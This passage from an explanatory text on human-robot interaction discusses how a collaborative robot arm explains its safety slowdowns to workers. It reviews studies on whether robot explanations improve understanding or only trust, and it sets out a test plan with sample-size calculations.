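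The arm can reply, "You may be right, but I can't see behind the trolley, so I have to stay slow until it moves." Admitting that she may be right doesn't compromise safety, since the arm never had evidence that anyone was there and slowed only because it couldn't rule it out. It can also admit that going slowly is delaying her and may turn out to have been unnecessary.

She might insist that she has only just looked. The arm can accept that too, and answer, "Someone could walk in there after you looked, and I wouldn't see them." The rule exists because of that risk, so looking once isn't enough. The arm needs to be able to see the area for as long as it runs at full speed.

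Whatever she says, the arm must not speed up in response, record her statement as a sensor reading, or lower the minimum visibility even once. It also shouldn't suggest that she is careless or lying. The Nao robot on the desk could treat a promise as an exception to its safety rule, but here a mistake might hurt a colleague who walks in behind the trolley and doesn't know about the conversation.

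The arm should then tell her what she can do. The quickest fix is to move the trolley. If it has to stay, the arm should refer her to the operator, preferably by name: "If the trolley has to stay there, please ask Maria, who runs this cell." The operator shouldn't be able to override the limit by talking to the arm either, but she can take the problem to whoever is responsible for the risk assessment, and they might add a second sensor or find another place for the trolley.

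The arm can act on unchecked information if doing so makes it more cautious. If the worker says "There's someone behind the trolley", the arm should stop at once, because a false alarm delays work by a few seconds, while ignoring a true one could lead to an injury. She should still press the emergency stop if someone is in danger, since a microphone can miss her voice in a noisy room.

Her report that nobody was there is also worth keeping. If workers tell the arm the same thing 20 times in a week, the trolley is probably in the wrong place, and the installer can move it without changing the safety limit.

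## Testing whether people understood

A worker may be able to repeat "I slow down so that I can stop before I touch you if you step towards me" without understanding it. To test her understanding, someone can describe a situation the sentence doesn't mention, such as a trolley parked in front of a sensor, and ask what the arm will do. If she expects it to slow down, she has used the purpose to predict what the arm will do in a new situation, which is the main reason for telling her the purpose. The test only makes sense if the reason the robot gives is true, so developers have to check that first. For a learned model, they can do this by changing one factor at a time.

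Many studies measure whether people liked the robot, trusted it or felt safe near it, which is easier than testing whether they understood it. Those things matter, but a robot can do well on any of them without anyone understanding it.

### Ratings of clarity and safety

In *ExpressMM*, Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed a small wheeled robot with an arm to a university mechatronics class. The robot followed a researcher around, held a tool for him, talked, gestured and declined unsafe requests. Afterwards 23 students rated it from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for statements such as "The robot's actions were easy to understand", but only 3 for feeling comfortable working near it and for whether it appeared safe, and nobody gave it a 5 on either. The abstract nevertheless says the students reported safe behaviour.

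These ratings can understandably differ, since a robot can make it very clear that it is about to do something alarming. The ratings don't show that the students understood the robot, because nobody asked the students to predict anything and there was no comparison group.

Two of the statements were negative, and the paper seems to interpret them in opposite ways. Both had a median of 4. The paper takes a 4 on "I would not trust the robot to safely hold objects" to mean distrust, but a 4 on a statement that the robot did not behave predictably to mean that it was predictable. If 4 means agreement in both cases, the students found the robot easy to understand but also unpredictable. Asking them what the robot would do next would have shown whether they could predict its behavior.

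Ratings also depend on when people give them. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort crates in a virtual-reality workshop while a humanoid robot fetched and carried for them. Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group saw the question after every third crate, and the other group could open it at any time.

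When the question appeared automatically, 93% of answers were positive, compared with 78% when people chose when to answer. The answers people volunteered also matched their later ratings of perceived safety much better. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that prompted people judged the last few seconds, which had gone well, even if the robot had come uncomfortably close earlier.

They also point out that the question was ambiguous. The robot stopped whenever it came within 1 m of anyone, so its distance was always technically "sufficient", even when it felt wrong. A thumbs-up could mean "It didn't hit anyone" or "I felt fine". An installer who wants to know how workers feel about the arm should ask about the feeling, and give them a button to press as soon as something bothers them. Neither method will show whether workers know why the arm keeps its distance.

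### Asking people to predict

Nair, Rossi and Rossi tested understanding more directly in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*. They cut videos of a robot handling laundry into clips and asked people to put them in order. This task and a few questions about the robot's intention gave a score from 0 to 8. The average was 7.19 with short captions such as "Folding the cloth", 6.63 with no captions and 5.75 with detailed ones. The groups had 6 to 21 people and none of the differences was statistically significant, so the paper's advice to use short explanations has little support. The captions also described the robot's actions, not its reasons. Putting clips in order shows that someone can reconstruct what the robot did, which is easier than predicting what it would do in another situation.

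*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis by Narayan (2025), comes closer to a proper test of whether people understand a robot's purpose. Its 39 participants, recruited online, learned how two simulated robots moved around a grid. One robot delivered packages, losing points for crossing mud and gaining them at charging stations. Participants saw coloured shapes in place of the mud and the stations, so they had to work out what the robot was avoiding from examples rather than common sense.

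Everyone watched the same demonstrations. Between them, participants practised on new layouts in one of three ways:

- The control group predicted the robot's path.
- The self-explanation group predicted the path and wrote down their reasoning.
- The erroneous-example group saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, then gave the right path and their reasoning. Most of the wrong paths were common mistakes from an earlier study.

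Anyone who got a practice question wrong saw the correct path. Participants then predicted the robots' paths on layouts they had never seen, and the 30 who came back 24 to 36 hours later did so again. Narayan scored each answer as right or wrong and measured how many points worse it was than the robot's own path. The second score distinguishes small mistakes from serious misunderstandings.

The three groups did not differ significantly on either score in either test. The abstract says that the two new methods improved how well people remembered the robot's behaviour, because those groups' average number of correct answers rose overnight while the control group's fell. But a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59, or 0.23 for the points score). Only 8 of the 13 people in the self-explanation group returned, so one or two of them could have produced the trend. Narayan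 estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 wrote mostly about what the robot gained or lost from the shapes. One wrote that a detour to a green shape was "not worth it". These 15 generally predicted the robot's behaviour better than people who copied the demonstrations or restated the goal. The other categories had only ten people in total, and good predictors may also write better explanations. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that people who know what a robot is weighing up can predict what it will do in new cases. Nobody told these participants the robot's reasons, so the study doesn't show whether hearing them would have helped.

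### Judging an explanation by people's decisions

Another way to measure understanding is to give people a robot's advice and see whether they know when to ignore it. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, did this in a simulated search of a town, with 140 people in the analysis. A robot scouted each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without gear was fatal and restarted the search.

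Half of the robot designs were always right. The others had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes called a dangerous building safe. Some robots reported only whether a building was safe, while others also reported how confident they were ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or what each sensor had detected.

With the reliable robot, explanations made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. With the faulty robot they made a large one:

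| With the faulty robot | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence | Verdict and sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Feeling of understanding it (1–7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Followed when it was right (estimate) | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Followed when it was wrong (estimate) | 57% | 28% | 34% |

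The paper does not report the last two rows, but they can be estimated from its averages. The robot was wrong 16.7% of the time. If that rate holds for each group, the difference between the share of recommendations people followed and the share of decisions they got right depends only on how often they followed the robot when it was wrong. The estimates are rough because people who had to restart encountered some buildings twice.

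With explanations, people followed a broken robot more when it was right and less when it was wrong, so their trust was better calibrated. Neither the trust rating nor the overall share of recommendations followed could have shown this. The trust rating in the first row looks like a failure on its own, because explanations raised trust in the broken robot almost to the level of trust in the perfect one (6.39 with no explanation).

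*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes a closely related design with four kinds of explanation, and again finds that better explanations of the faulty robot were associated with better decisions. Wang (2018) argues that differences between people's behaviour and the trust they report can reveal what they are thinking. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends combining a trust questionnaire with a measure of behaviour, such as how often people comply. This advice is good but incomplete, because compliance when the robot is right needs to be counted separately from compliance when it is wrong.

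### When an empty reason works as well as a real one

People may respond to being given a reason without taking in what it was. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, someone asked to jump the queue at a library copier. When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed if she said "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

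Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested explanations in an app that recommends meals. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan a diet for their imaginary mother. One group got no explanations, one got real ones, and the third got "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but explain nothing, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

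Participants' median rating of their trust in the algorithm and its recommendations was 3 out of 5 with no explanation, 4 with an empty one and 5 with a real one. The app recommended salad for lunch, although the scenario said that the mother liked salad least. Nobody in the group without explanations chose salad, but four out of ten people in each of the other groups did. With ten people per group, these results are only hints, and Eiband and colleagues don't claim more.

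Empty or misleading explanations don't always make people trust a system more. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess, with help from an AI, whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. People were less likely to follow the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. So an explanation can raise or lower trust depending on how sensible it looks, regardless of how well the system works.

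A test of whether people understood a robot's explanation can include a control group that hears an empty reason of about the same length as the real one. A robot arm could say, "I am slowing down because I have to move at a lower speed at the moment." If people who hear the real reason trust the arm more than people who hear no reason, but predict its behavior no better than people who hear the empty one, the content of the real reason has not helped them understand the arm.

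### When people only feel that they understand

In the meal-app study, eight of the ten people who got empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the app processed their data, compared with six of the ten who got real explanations and two of the ten who got none. The scouting experiment by Wang and colleagues showed a milder version of the same problem. People who heard only a confidence figure felt that they understood the robot about as well as people who heard the sensor readings. They also made good decisions, but they could not have known from the figure that the camera was the faulty part.

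In a larger study, *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared how well people felt they understood robots with how well they actually did. They analysed answers from about 100 people, who each judged whether robots would succeed at 16 household tasks. Before each task, people saw some combination of four pieces of information: the robot's estimated chance of success, its predicted type of failure, its past success rate on a similar task, and how it had failed on that task. Then they watched a video of what happened.

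Each of the four facts made people more likely to say they had enough information. Only the estimated chance of success improved their predictions, and even then they were right just 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better. The comparison is a little unfair, because Sheidlower and colleagues inferred the predictions from confidence ratings and counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure. Even so, these results give little evidence that people understood the robots well, although they felt well informed.

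An explanation can raise people's ratings of their own understanding without improving their predictions of what the robot will do. To detect this, a study has to collect both measures from the same people and include a group that gets no explanation as a baseline. It also helps to ask for the rating both before and after the predictions, because people's confidence in their understanding tends to drop once they have to spell it out, an effect psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". A worker whose rating drops sharply after eight questions about a robot arm has learned from the test that they understood the arm less well than they thought.

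Ratings of how informative a lesson was have a similar weakness. While piloting the grid-world study, Narayan noticed that people often found practice questions more informative when the questions confirmed what they already believed. A worker may therefore give her lowest rating to the question that corrects her mistake about the arm.

### When people follow a robot that is wrong

By the estimate above, people who got only a verdict from the faulty scout followed it in more than half of the cases where it was wrong. The experiment with the visibly faulty home robot showed that people may follow a robot even when they rate their trust in it as low.

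Nayyar (2020) raises the question of whether explanations help or harm when robots guide people out of a building in an emergency. A robot that explains itself might persuade more people to follow it, but that only helps if it is heading for an exit. Listening to the explanation also takes time that people may not have.

A study can distinguish good judgement from blind obedience only if the robot is sometimes wrong. If every recommendation is correct, both lead people to follow the robot. Researchers should report separately how often people followed the robot when it was right and when it was wrong, and compare both figures with those of a group that got no explanation.

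The arm at the workbench makes a general statement about stopping rather than recommendations, so the equivalent of a wrong recommendation is a situation where that statement doesn't apply. A worker who takes the stated purpose as a guarantee will get those situations wrong, and may do so more often than someone who never heard the purpose.

### A test plan for the arm

In the planned test, everyone watches the same videos of the arm slowing down as someone approaches. One group hears the next action, "I am slowing down", and another hears the purpose, "I slow down so that I can stop before I touch you if you step towards me." If the budget allows, a third group hears the empty reason. Everyone then predicts what the arm will do in eight new situations, and learns only at the end whether they were right. Videos or drawings are enough to present these situations, and nobody should test the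 last three on a real arm.

| Situation | Correct prediction | Does the stated purpose cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stands just outside the usual slowing distance, and the arm picks up a much heavier part | It slows down | Yes |
| A trolley blocks a sensor, with nobody nearby | It slows down | Yes |
| Someone walks past 3 m away | It stays at full speed | Yes |
| A worker who was too close takes a big step back | It speeds up | Yes |
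| A worker leans right in towards the slowed arm | It stops | Yes |
| A worker reaches under the bench, where the sensors can't see | It doesn't stop for her hand | No |
| Someone runs at the arm | It may not stop in time | No |
| A worker guides the arm by hand | It keeps moving while she holds it | No |

The third and fourth situations reveal who has learned to answer "it slows down" to everything. The sixth question should state that the sensors can't detect anything under the bench, because nobody could work that out from the purpose. It tests whether people trust the general statement over a fact that contradicts it. If the message being tested already mentions the bench, the question should use a different blind spot, so that people have to make a prediction rather than repeat a warning.

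The number of people needed depends on how large an improvement is worth detecting. Suppose 60% of people who hear next-action messages answer a question correctly, and the installer wants to detect a rise to 75%. The usual settings allow a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). These settings contribute the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 to the standard formula. With one answer per person, each group needs

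(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

or about 150 people. Most of the studies in this section had between 6 and 40 people per group.

Asking each person several questions reduces that number, but by less than one might hope. Someone who has misunderstood the arm will tend to get many questions wrong, so her second answer adds less information than an answer from someone new. If each person answers *m* questions, each group needs about

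150 × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*) / *m*

people, where *ρ* measures how alike one person's answers are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each person gets everything right or everything wrong.

| Questions per person | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 49 | 72 | 94 |
| 8 | 32 | 59 | 85 |
| 20 | 22 | 51 | 79 |

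With *ρ* at 0.3, going from one question to eight reduces the number of people needed per group by 91, while going from eight to twenty reduces it by only another 8. A pilot can give a rough estimate of *ρ*. The analysis also has to account for several answers coming from the same person, as Coroiu and colleagues did by modelling individual answers separately from facts about each person. Treating 59 people with eight answers each as 472 independent people would make chance differences look real. Eight questions also cover only eight situations, so a result can depend on one unusually easy question.

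### Counting the dangerous mistakes separately

Expecting the arm to stop when it won't is far more dangerous than the opposite mistake, but the overall score counts both equally. The share of correct decisions in the scouting experiment also counts both kinds of mistake equally, though one wasted time and the other was fatal.

The invented results below show how much that can hide.

| Correct answers | Next-action messages | Purpose |
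|---|---|---|
| Five situations the purpose covers | 60% | 90% |
| Three situations it doesn't cover | 60% | 50% |
| All eight | 60% | 75% |

Including the purpose in the message produced the improvement the installer hoped for. But in the three situations where the arm can't be relied on to stop, the share of people who think it will stop rose from 40% to 50%. The message needs rewording before anyone works next to the arm.

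A study of the size planned above would probably miss a rise in dangerous mistakes from 40% to 50%. Detecting it takes about 385 people per group with one answer each, or about 205 if each person answers three such questions and *ρ* is 0.3. A report that dangerous mistakes "did not increase significantly" would therefore mean very little. It is safer to decide beforehand how many dangerous mistakes are acceptable, look at each of the three questions separately, and add a warning to the message wherever the number exceeds that limit.

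Few factories have hundreds of workers to spare for an experiment, so the comparison will usually have to use people recruited online. The installer can then ask the people who will work beside the arm the same eight questions. That group will be too small to show how common a mistake is. If none of ten workers makes the mistake about the bench, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. But the answers can show which workers misunderstand the arm. Anyone who expects it to stop for a hand it can't see needs a demonstration before their first shift, and the same question again a week later.
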